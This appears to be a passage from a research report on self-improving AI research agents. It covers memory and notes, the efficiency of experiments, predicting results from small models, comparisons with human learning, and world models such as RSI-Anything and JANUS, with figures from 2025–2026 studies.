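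A harder test is whether lessons from one task help with a different one. Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this on six machine-learning tasks, including ones that involved photographs of diseased leaves, pictures of cats and dogs, and a small language model. Agents kept detailed notes on each task. After every round, other agents condensed these into notes for each family of tasks and a set of general lessons. The comparison agents had no notes. Both groups had 40 attempts per task and at most ten minutes of training per attempt.

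The agents with shared notes did better on five of the six tasks, with an average gain of 1.00%. The largest gain was on cassava leaves, where accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.9%. Results on NanoGPT were nearly equal, and results on one task were slightly worse. These effects are small, and the group with notes also used extra model calls to write the notes. In Li and colleagues' work, repeated NanoGPT runs varied by far more than the difference Jaiswal found.

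The notebooks are better evidence that lessons can carry over. On the cassava task, an agent found that the training code was waiting for images to load. The shared lesson was to check for this before changing the model. An agent working on the cats and dogs task then doubled the number of loading processes from 8 to 16, a setting it worked out for itself. This allowed about 145 passes through the data instead of 86 and reduced the error by 9.3%. Jaiswal selected these cases by hand, so they do not show how often a note helped or misled an agent.

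### A useful lesson at the right moment

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate memory called Recuris. It stores skills, which are short written procedures learned from earlier tasks. During a task, it also keeps a list of goals and marks each one as done only when the environment confirms it. After a batch of failures, a separate agent works out which part of the memory caused them and edits it. Recuris keeps the edit only if it passes a test on other tasks.

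Recuris raised the success rate in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 12 of them, so the effect is less certain than the first figure suggests. Ten of the 37 combinations used Terminal-Bench, where memory carried over only between attempts at the same task. Thirteen runs meant to carry lessons from one Terminal-Bench task to another produced no edit that passed the test, because the tasks had too little in common.

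The clearest results come from a simulated shop where an agent handles returns and exchanges. Yu and colleagues removed parts of the agent's memory and ran each version 456 times.

| Version of the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No added memory | 58.1% |
| Stored skills only | 60.1% |
| Checked list of goals only | 82.0% |
| All skills shown at every turn, for the model to choose from | 65.6% |
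| Full Recuris, which supplies a skill when the model is about to use it | 83.6% |

The stored skills alone added 2.0 points, which could easily be chance, while the list of goals added 23.9. The agents nearly always looked up the information they needed. When they failed, it was usually because they agreed on a return with the customer and then never entered it in the database.

Long-term memory probably still contributed, even though the list of goals lasts for only one task. Recuris revises the form of the list and the rules for checking it after failures, and its starting memory, before any revision, gave no measurable gain. Much of what it retained from earlier tasks was probably a better procedure for keeping track of goals, rather than facts.

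Notes of this kind can also remain useful after the model that produced them is replaced. Yu and colleagues built the shop memory from the failures of one mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to other models. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 17.8 points and Claude Opus 5's by 15.6. A successor could therefore start with its predecessor's lessons without first being trained on them.

The gains compounded only briefly. In the best of three runs, the first round of edits added 10.5 points on 86 unseen tasks and the second added 7.0, but the final version was only 9.3 points above the start. Another run stopped improving after two rounds. The third produced a memory that the agent did not retrieve on any of the 86 tasks. The agent that edited the memory also did not change between rounds, so a better memory never made it better at editing.

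Some researchers now search for better designs for the memory itself. *Oral Session II* (2026), part of a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the machine-learning conference ICLR, included a talk on this approach, *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*.

### Will long contexts be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need to learn by updating their weights during use. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that they do and also sets out the opposing case.

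Supporters of that case point out that models already learn within a session from whatever is in their context, and that they are getting better at it. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful. If a context could hold six months of work, a model could learn the job in the same way, without any change to its weights. Context windows have grown a great deal, and supporters see no reason for them to stop. Training on thousands of varied tasks would teach the model the general skill of learning from its context.

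Patel doubts that this skill will extend so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may do worse when its context is longer than those it trained on. Training on short tasks may therefore not prepare a model for six months of work. A model also needs more storage as it learns from more users, because it stores intermediate results for every piece of text in its context. People instead compress what they learn, which Patel thinks helps them to generalise.

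Patel also argues that AI companies are wasting a chance to improve their models. They spend perhaps 30% to 50% of their computing power on running models for users, and that work does little to improve the models. Yet use reveals the mistakes a model really makes and exposes it to the unwritten knowledge of the organisations it works for. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship.

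Notes weaken both positions, because they preserve lessons between sessions without changing the weights or requiring an enormous context. Suppose each experiment produces 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of code, output and reasoning. A search of 700 experiments would then fill 3.5 million tokens, but a 50-token summary of each would need only 35,000. ReASearch does roughly this, compressing its history whenever it passes 90,000 tokens and keeping the lessons. The shop experiment also suggests that a larger context may not be enough by itself. The success rate was 18 points lower when the model was shown every skill at every turn than when it was given the relevant one at the right time.

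A short summary is less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. An experienced researcher may sense that a training curve looks wrong without being able to write a rule for it. If much of research judgement is like this, Patel's argument applies more strongly to choosing experiments than to remembering their results. The experiments above can't settle this because none of them compared notes with updates to the weights.

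### How memory preserves mistakes

A false lesson can do more damage than no lesson, because an agent with memory applies it repeatedly. In Jaiswal's experiment, averaging a model's weights over recent training steps reduced the error on a cats-and-dogs task from 0.146 to 0.112. The agents recorded this in their notes as a rule for all the image tasks. The method then failed badly on one leaf task and hurt results on another, so the agents narrowed the rule to say that the method should be tested on each task.

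That mistake came to light because the rule was to do something, and doing it gave bad results. A false lesson to avoid something is harder to correct, since agents stop collecting the evidence that would disprove it. On the cats and dogs task, a run that averaged predictions over mirrored pictures crashed because of an unrelated programming error. In the notes, the run was marked as invalid, not as a failure of the method. After an agent fixed the code, the method lowered the error from 0.102 to 0.097. If the run had been recorded only as a failure, later agents would probably not have tried the method again.

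Chance can also fill a memory with false successes. Suppose that 680 of 700 changes are useless, and that random variation makes 5% of the useless ones look like improvements. The agent would record 34 false successes alongside 20 real ones, so most of its advice on what works would be wrong. Retesting each apparent success once would leave about two false ones. Karpathy tested the autoresearch changes together on a larger model, which is good evidence for the whole set but weaker evidence for each individual change.

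Noise can also lead a system to reject good lessons. Recuris tested each proposed edit on only 10 to 14 tasks, and with so few tasks, two runs with the same memory could differ by about 12 points. It rejected 18 edits based on these tests, but at least three of them later clearly improved results on the larger set of unseen tasks.

Repeating tests doesn't help when the evaluator is biased, because each test has the same error and the system records the wrong conclusion with more confidence. The early batch size in nanochat is a mild example. Karpathy had tuned it on a 12-layer model, where about half a million tokens per training step worked well, and more tests on that model would have supported the choice. Larger models trained better with about a million. Correcting the setting helped cut the record training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, and Karpathy then replaced the fixed number with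 a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth.

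## What does sample efficiency add?

Sample efficiency determines how many results an agent needs, while memory lets it reuse the results it already has. The term "sample efficiency" covers three different quantities, which people often confuse when they argue about it.

Training-data efficiency is how little data a developer needs to train a model to a given level of skill. In-session efficiency is how few examples a trained model needs in its context to learn something new. Experimental efficiency is how few trials an agent needs to answer a research question, such as whether a new learning rate lowers the error. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that frontier models train on trillions of words, yet can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. The same model might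 still use a hundred training runs to answer a question that ten could answer.

Experimental efficiency matters most directly for self-improvement. Training text mostly exists already, and putting a few examples in a prompt takes almost no compute or time, but every new experiment an agent runs ties up chips and takes time.

### Ten experiments or a hundred

Much of that cost comes from noise. Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different errors because each starts from a different random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. Suppose a change lowers the error by $\delta$, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For the expected gap between the two versions to be twice its standard error, an agent needs

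$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version. If the change is worth 0.4 standard deviations, $n$ is 50, so one finding costs 100 runs.

A smarter agent runs both versions on the same seeds and compares them pair by pair. If nine tenths of the variance comes from the seed, and the seed affects both versions equally, subtracting one result from the other removes that share of the variance. The agent then needs 5 runs of each version, or 10 in all.

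The table shows the average number of findings per round if both agents have enough computing power for 100 runs in the first round and each finding lets the same chips complete 1% more runs. In the last column, each finding also raises the number of runs needed for the next one by 2%, because the agent makes the easy discoveries first.

| Round | 100 runs per finding | 10 runs per finding | 10 runs at first, then rising |
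|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Total | 5.1 | 63.3 | 42.1 |

Without the extra difficulty, a tenfold advantage grows to about twelvefold in five rounds. When the difficulty is added, the efficient agent slows down as it uses up the easy findings, but it is still far ahead because the other agent would make only 4.9 findings under the same rule.

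The efficient agent doesn't get better at experimenting in either case. It would do so only if some of its findings reduced the number of runs it needs per finding, as the shared seeds did. An agent can make that particular reduction only once, much like the compiler that speeds itself up.

Choosing the right trials can save even more of them than reducing noise. If one of 1,000 edits broke a training script, an agent that checks them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. An agent that tests half of the edits together, then keeps halving whichever group contains the bad edit, needs about ten. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that in theory this kind of active learning can be exponentially more efficient than indiscriminate training. Research questions are seldom this easy to split, though, because edits interact and each test result is noisy.

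### Do agents differ in what they learn from a run?

Results vary widely between models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the contest in which Kimi K3 built its testing tool. The agents had no internet access and started from a script that needed 3,290 training steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. GPT-5.5 got only 8% of the way.

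Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas. When Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours, the ranking barely changed, so the best models didn't lead just because they ran more trials. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one seed, or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful normalisation method because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran eight only when the result seemed worth it.

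Prime Intellect also tested the agents by giving them a slightly too large estimate of the noise and deliberately not mentioning that results vary much less when a run is repeated on the same seed. The agent measured the noise itself in 62 of about 100 runs and discovered the same-seed effect in 42. Several models then redesigned their tests to use shared seeds. The runs that measured the noise cluster near the top of the results, though better models also do many other things well. The ranking is also uncertain, because Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued the most promising attempt.

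Choosing trials carefully matters more when each one takes a lot of computing time. In August 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, described an agent that searched for the best mixture of training data for a model that reads images and text. Each training run took about 38 hours. The agent used 11,000 chip-hours to train 19 models and raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The human-built mixture it beat had taken more than 200,000 chip-hours to develop. The agent drew on the dataset and findings from that earlier work, so the eighteenfold difference overstates how much compute it saved.

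The agent also wasted some of its runs. It spent three days trying to fix a weakness on school science questions by changing the training data. Then it read the grading code and found that the grader rejected a correct answer letter if a blank line and an explanation followed it. One of its models trailed the baseline by 64.6% to 69.2% under the faulty grader, but beat it by 77.6% to 76.0% under a corrected one. Reading the code used no training time, and doing it first would have saved several days.

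### Can small experiments predict large ones?

An agent can also use less compute per trial by running each trial on a small model. This helps only if small models rank the options in the same order as large ones. *DataDecide* and *Signal and Noise* (2025) measure this by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options that the small models put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

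*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, by Arkil Patel, Siva Reddy and colleagues (2026), ranked 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion parameters (individual weights) by training a small model on each collection. Very small models mostly guess on benchmarks, so their scores are of little use for comparing the collections. The researchers instead measured how often the next word in a worked solution was among a model's five likeliest predictions. This measure can show differences between models with as few as 4 million parameters, long before they can solve any problems.

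The method put more than 85% of the 300 pairs in the right order. Each small model used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the large one, so all 25 together would use about 0.025% of one full training run. Matching that accuracy with benchmark scores took more than a tenth of a full run per collection, or at least two and a half full runs for all 25. These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked the best of 80 measures after seeing how they did on these collections.

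*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also reports evidence that weak models can be informative. On two tasks, small models did no better than guessing, but their predictions still correlated highly with those of large models. In *DataDecide* (2025), which supplied the 25 collections, extrapolating from curves fitted to models of several sizes worked no better, for the same computing power, than ranking the collections at a single small size.

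Small experiments alone cannot establish that their results hold at a larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about scaling laws, the curves that researchers use to extrapolate from small models and must check with larger runs. In Karpathy's nanochat, the agent's changes carried over to a larger model but the original batch size did not. A billion parameters is also far below the size of a frontier model. An agent can screen ideas with very little compute, but it still needs some large, slow runs to confirm them, and those may come to use most of its compute.

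### Grindability

Dwarkesh Patel, whose June 2026 essay on learning from use came up in connection with memory, calls a task "grindable" if an AI system can attempt it many times in parallel, always from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. This makes trials easy to run.

Patel uses the idea to explain why AI models had improved faster at coding than at operating a computer. Both tasks are easy to check, since a developer can see whether a program passes its tests or an online order goes through. But while a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers have to build imitations of such sites first, which takes a lot of labour.

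Running a business or winning an election is much harder to learn through repeated attempts. Feedback takes months or years, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. A learner that needs thousands of attempts makes little progress in these domains, so Patel concludes that sample efficiency matters most there.

AI research contains tasks of both kinds. Karpathy's autoresearch, with its five-minute trials, is about as suited to trial and error as research gets. It could complete 456 trials in the 38 hours that one Hugging Face run takes. At the success rate of Karpathy's agent, just under 3%, 19 trials would give about half a success on average, so Hugging Face's agent couldn't have made progress by trying things at random. Choosing the architecture of a frontier model is even less suited to trial and error, because a full test can take months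 and nobody will pay for a hundred of them.

Self-improvement should therefore go fastest in code optimisation and small training runs, and slowest where ideas can only be tested in a large run or in the outside world. Progress at coding can add to the skills that AI systems can improve through repeated practice. For example, Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build accurate copies of applications themselves.

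### The comparison with human learning

In the same essay, Patel says models are about a millionth as sample efficient as people during training. The figure comes from comparing word counts, as Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is at least 50,000 and could exceed a million. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that raised $180 million to work on the problem, puts it between 100,000 and a million, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

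Word counts leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. But people born blind or deaf receive far less of this data and are no less intelligent in general, so the extra data probably doesn't explain much.

Another possible explanation is the size of the brain, since larger models need less data. Patel tests this with the formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a language model's error as

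$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term and does nothing to the last one. With the published exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the middle term of a model that makes the best use of its computing power is 0.82 times the last. The last term can then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error returns to its old level, which allows the developer to use $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. If the formula holds that far, size alone can't account for a gap of many thousands.

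*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison between people and neural networks. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move, whereas a network often starts from nothing. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders, keys or enemies. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish the game instead of less than two.

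Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers in the comments that the gap remains in a fair comparison, because no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Patel makes a similar point about language models. Even after general training, they need example work from hundreds of experts and up to thousands of attempts at each practice task to learn a new professional skill. Prior knowledge seems to explain why models learn quickly within a session, but not why they need so much more data to learn by changing their weights.

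Patel also sets out a common reply, that this hardly matters commercially because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Even a wasteful training run that cost a billion dollars would add only ten cents to each of ten billion sessions. Spreading the cost works well for skills that many users want and that have plenty of examples to learn from, but less well for research at the frontier. A successful experiment can benefit every later model, but its cost comes before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and most experiments, like most of those in Karpathy's search, find nothing useful.

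### How far has data-efficient training come?

Researchers have made progress when they limit the data and let the computing power grow. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person takes in while growing up. With so little text, a model trained in the ordinary way soon starts to memorise it. To counter this, they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that even with unlimited computing power, ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match this method's best result. When they trained an existing model further on mathematics, 4 billion tokens used this way gave better results than 73 billion used in the standard way.

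Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. Users would need to run only one model, although the developer still has to train all eight.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the data, trained each new copy partly to imitate the previous one, and combined the copies' predictions. After 256 passes, they matched what an ordinary baseline would achieve with about 12 times the data. Continuing to 960 passes raised this to 12.9 times, a gain of about 8% for almost four times the computing power. Better methods can also save computing power. Their system needed only 56 passes to match what a strong set of separately trained models achieved in 256.

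Some of these gains add together, while others overlap. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewording the training text improves even a large group of models whose predictions are averaged, but first training each model to imitate an earlier one of the same kind does not. Saving data can also increase the total computing power needed. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), small models learned from less text when they imitated a teacher model, but in two of three cases they used more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same result.

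None of this comes close to human learning. A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. The best system from Mandal and colleagues, trained on 100 million tokens, answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most with four options. A thirteenfold gain closes only a small part of a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

### Would a better learning algorithm feed on itself?

The argument for this is that a learning algorithm affects everything the system learns afterwards. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that automated researchers could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm inside a data centre, and that it would then work elsewhere. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, was designed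 for text but also works for images and sound.

Forethought also describes a problem, the "paradigm tax", that such an algorithm would solve. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an agent invents a replacement, its successor will have only the agent's write-up to learn from, so the successor may be a worse researcher with the new technique than with the old one. With a more sample-efficient algorithm, the successor could learn from that write-up, and each discovery would become easier to build on. This is a better argument for compounding than the general one because it identifies what would otherwise hold back the next round.

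Extra computing power can partly substitute for sample efficiency. In the worked example, the agent that needs 100 runs per finding would match the other agent in the first round if it had ten times as many chips. An AI company could also deal with the paradigm tax by having agents write millions of examples of a new technique. Forethought expects such data problems to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. But more chips don't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and chips used this way aren't available for other work.

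Simulated data works in some cases. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which a model was first trained on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, which contain no language, and then learned from real text up to 1.6 times faster. In another experiment, synthetic documents made from a fixed collection gave up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

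Neither method can supply facts that nobody has recorded. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, and that even a huge gain in sample efficiency is useless when there is nothing to learn from. People have written a great deal about negotiation, but there is hardly any record of the steps that made negotiations succeed. A simulation can't fill the gap when the outcome depends on what customers or voters will do. Reed's objection is weaker within AI research, where a company can run experiments to produce the missing data and can observe its own agents at work.

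The evidence doesn't yet support the claim that a better learning algorithm is the improvement most likely to lead to further improvements. Most of the measured gains in training-data efficiency require extra computing power, which leaves less for experiments. A company that needed 256 passes for every trial could run far fewer trials. None of the studies above tested whether a model trained on less data is better at choosing or interpreting experiments. Forethought itself is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved over time.

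For now, an agent probably benefits sooner from better experimental methods than from better learning algorithms. It can write "compare both versions on the same seed" in its notes and benefit from the next run onwards, whereas a new learning algorithm helps only after someone has trained a successor with it.

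## What does world modelling add?

Better experimental methods reduce the number of runs needed for each finding, but most of an agent's runs still test ideas that fail. A world model can screen out some of those ideas before the agent tests them. The number of runs this saves depends on how many bad ideas the model screens out and how many good ones it screens out by mistake.

### The arithmetic of a filter

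Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments to find 20 changes that helped. Suppose a predictor had screened the 700 ideas first, passing 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The agent would have run 152 experiments instead of 700 and found 16 of the 20 helpful changes. A stricter predictor might pass half of the good ideas and only 5% of the bad ones.

| Filter (invented) | Experiments run | Good changes found | Runs per good change |
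|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 20 | 35 |
| Loose: passes 80% of good ideas, 20% of bad | 152 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Strict: passes 50% of good ideas, 5% of bad | 44 | 10 | 4.4 |

The better filter depends on whether ideas or runs are scarcer. With a fixed list of 700 ideas, the strict filter loses half the discoveries. But a language model can write a new idea in seconds. If the agent spends 152 runs on a longer list of about 2,400 equally promising ideas, it finds about 35 good changes with the strict filter, more than twice as many as with the loose one.

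If a share $p$ of all ideas are good, and the filter passes a share $s$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, the share of runs that succeed is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

When good ideas are rare, the filter multiplies the success rate by almost $s/f$, which is 4 for the loose filter and 10 for the strict one. If half of all ideas work, the loose filter raises the success rate to 80%, a factor of only 1.6. Filtering therefore helps most late in a search, when the easy gains are gone and most ideas fail.

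A filter's mistakes are hard to find because the agent never sees how a rejected idea would have turned out. The loose filter rejects 548 ideas, four of them good, and a random sample of 50 of the rejected ideas would usually include none of those four.

### How well can models predict experiments?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 269 ideas for eight past machine-learning competitions. Given the task, the current code and its score, and the proposed change, each model predicted the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and the worst, Kimi K3, did so for 69%.

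The figure of 82% is close to the loose filter, but it probably overstates the models' ability. The ideas were for changing middling solutions, which are easy to improve, and the researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. All five models were more accurate when the researchers excluded ideas that barely changed the score. Most changes to well-tuned code have small effects, so predictions are likely to be least accurate there, which is also where a filter would save the most.

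An agent also needs to know which idea is best. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so they shared about half of their variation with the real outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranks highest gives $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the improvement over the average idea that the best available idea would give. For Kimi K3, the figure is 36%. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

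When changes in the score were large, all five models had predicted smaller ones. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues call this underestimation, but a forecaster with incomplete information should hedge towards the average. An agent needs to know how much change to expect after a given prediction. For each standard deviation of predicted change, that is roughly $R^2$ divided by the slope of the fitted line, or 0.49/0.61. So when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, which means its predictions were slightly too large by this measure.

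Records of past experiments help a great deal in predicting which changes will improve an AI model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 chip-hours. In one test, a predictor had to choose 3 of 16 proposed changes to a small language model. The researchers measured the gain it lost by missing the best change, in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of the model's error on text). Choosing at random lost 13.2. Claude Opus 5 lost 2.8 using only its general knowledge, and 0.7 after reading the records of 320 earlier experiments.

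Thirteen language models took a similar ranking test, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. More reasoning helped much less. Without records, reasoning at maximum effort raised Opus 5's rank correlation with the real results from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas with records it reached 0.89 at low effort. Long-term memory therefore improves world modelling as well as preventing repeated mistakes.

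The benefit to a whole search was smaller. Over eight rounds and 24 experiments, starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain by 15.8%, and starting with records from four other settings raised it by 11.6%. Even a mediocre predictor will probably find a good change in 24 attempts.

A predictor can also forecast more than a score. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages. An agent can use this predicted output to fix the program before running it. The predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. Agents that used the model to choose among four candidates at each step scored up to 22.1% higher on average and spent less time on real runs. *Can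 We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predict-then-verify agent scored 6% higher and converged six times faster than agents that run every candidate.

### RSI-Anything: updating the predictor

In most of these experiments, the predictor stayed the same during the search. *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can update both the agent and its world model. Its code-repair experiment shows how a round of this loop works.

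1. A coding model proposes four ways to repair a faulty program.
2. The world model predicts how each version will do on a set of tests, and ranks the four.
3. The system runs only the top-ranked version and stores the result next to the prediction.
4. It then compares predictions with results and classes the world model as reliable, unreliable or insufficiently tested.
5. If the world model is unreliable and there are enough data, the system trains it further on the observed results.
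6. The system checks the new version by itself and then together with the agent. If either check fails, it goes back to the previous version.

Cui and colleagues applied parts of this loop to several kinds of task.

| Task | Comparison | RSI-Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing programs | 26.3%, with a fixed checking model of the same size | 31.2% |
| Ticking the right boxes on a web page | 51%, before any updates | 99% |
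| Planning laboratory procedures | 21.8%, first version | 46.0%, fifth version |
| Best chemical yield after 20 experiments | 87.5%, Bayesian optimisation | 93.0% |
| Best chemical yield after 40 experiments, second reaction screen | 82.2%, Bayesian optimisation | 96.2% |

Code repair gives the clearest evidence about the world model, because the coding model never changed and every method used about 3.7 test runs per task. Picking a repair at random solved 26.0% of the tasks. Using a world model that was never updated raised this to 29.2%, which was 2.8 points more than the checking model (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.5). Updating the world model added another 2.0 points, but this is weak evidence that updating helped, because the gain is only about 12 of 600 attempts and Cui and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

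The other results are harder to attribute to the world model. On the web page task, a comparison system reached 98%. On OSWorld, a broader test of computer use, RSI-Anything raised the starting agent's success rate by 18.4%, while an earlier method raised it by 12.3%. The chemistry predictor was built on a model already trained on many other reactions, whereas Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method, usually learns only from the experiments it runs. Much of the difference may therefore come from prior knowledge of chemistry.

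The laboratory scores come closest to a test of compounding, and they show diminishing returns. The four updates added 16.2, 4.0, 2.6 and 1.5 points. Over the last two updates, each gain was about 0.6 times the one before. This ratio is the $k$ from Yudkowsky's compiler example. If that continued, the score would level off at about 48%. There was no version without a world model, so the world model's share of the gain is unknown.

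None of these experiments shows an agent and its world model repeatedly improving each other. Code repair updated only the world model, and the laboratory results cover only the agent. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that showing sustained mutual improvement would require updating both over many rounds on one task.

### JANUS: revising the agent and the predictor together

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, built a research agent whose world model changes through written notes instead of training. The agent proposes several experiments, and the world model, which is itself a language model, compares them in pairs. It judges how much each would improve the current best result ($g_1$), how much it would reveal about what to try next ($g_2$), and how many useful follow-ups it would open up ($g_3$). The priority of an experiment is

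$$\frac{g_1 + \beta g_2 + \gamma g_3}{1 + \beta + \gamma}$$

where the system adjusts the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ according to recent progress and the remaining budget. After the chosen experiment, the agent revises its notes on proposing and coding, and the world model revises its notes on prediction.

JANUS averaged 41.1 on a benchmark of 30 machine-learning research tasks, where the best human-designed method scores 50 on each measure. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 38.9 with the same language model, and Karpathy's autoresearch averaged 25.9. JANUS beat every human-designed method on 13 tasks, and Codex did so on 11. Switching to a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the JANUS and Codex averages by almost 6 points each, more than the original 2.2-point gap between them.

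Liu and colleagues also ran JANUS on three longer tasks: training a small language model, speeding up an attention routine on a graphics chip, and predicting the traits of maize plants from their genes and the weather. Codex needed on average 7.5, 2.2 and 1.5 times as many experiments as JANUS to reach the same results. The 7.5 average is less impressive than it looks because it includes a ratio of 43 at one performance level. JANUS probably reached that level in its first experiment, and one good early result can raise the average considerably.

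Removing the world model lowered performance on all three tasks, but it also removed the mechanism for revising notes, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of prediction. Disabling revisions to each set of notes separately is more informative. Progress was more likely to stall on plateaus when the world model's notes weren't revised, plausibly because a world model with outdated notes keeps recommending directions that the search has already exhausted. When the agent's notes weren't revised, progress was slower throughout. Liu and colleagues show these effects as curves and do not state their sizes.

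### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can reach a wide range of goals over many steps, its behaviour must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. The proof rules out, for such agents, an alternative that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to it directly.

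The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent chooses between two goals for 100 presses, either seeing the door open at most $k$ times or seeing it open more than $k$ times, and its first move shows which goal it chose. A competent agent picks the second goal if $k$ is 10 and the first if $k$ is 60. Its choice switches when $k$ is near 30, so an observer who varies $k$ can work out the probability from the agent's choices alone.

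Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate obtained in this way. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For the lever, with $n = 101$ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the limit rises to 0.092. Long-term goals therefore require an accurate model even from an agent that often fails.

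The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action works 2% of the time, the same perfect agent's error can be 0.02, as large as the probability. Searches for better AI designs often have success rates about that low, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent can tell a design with a small chance of working from one with none.

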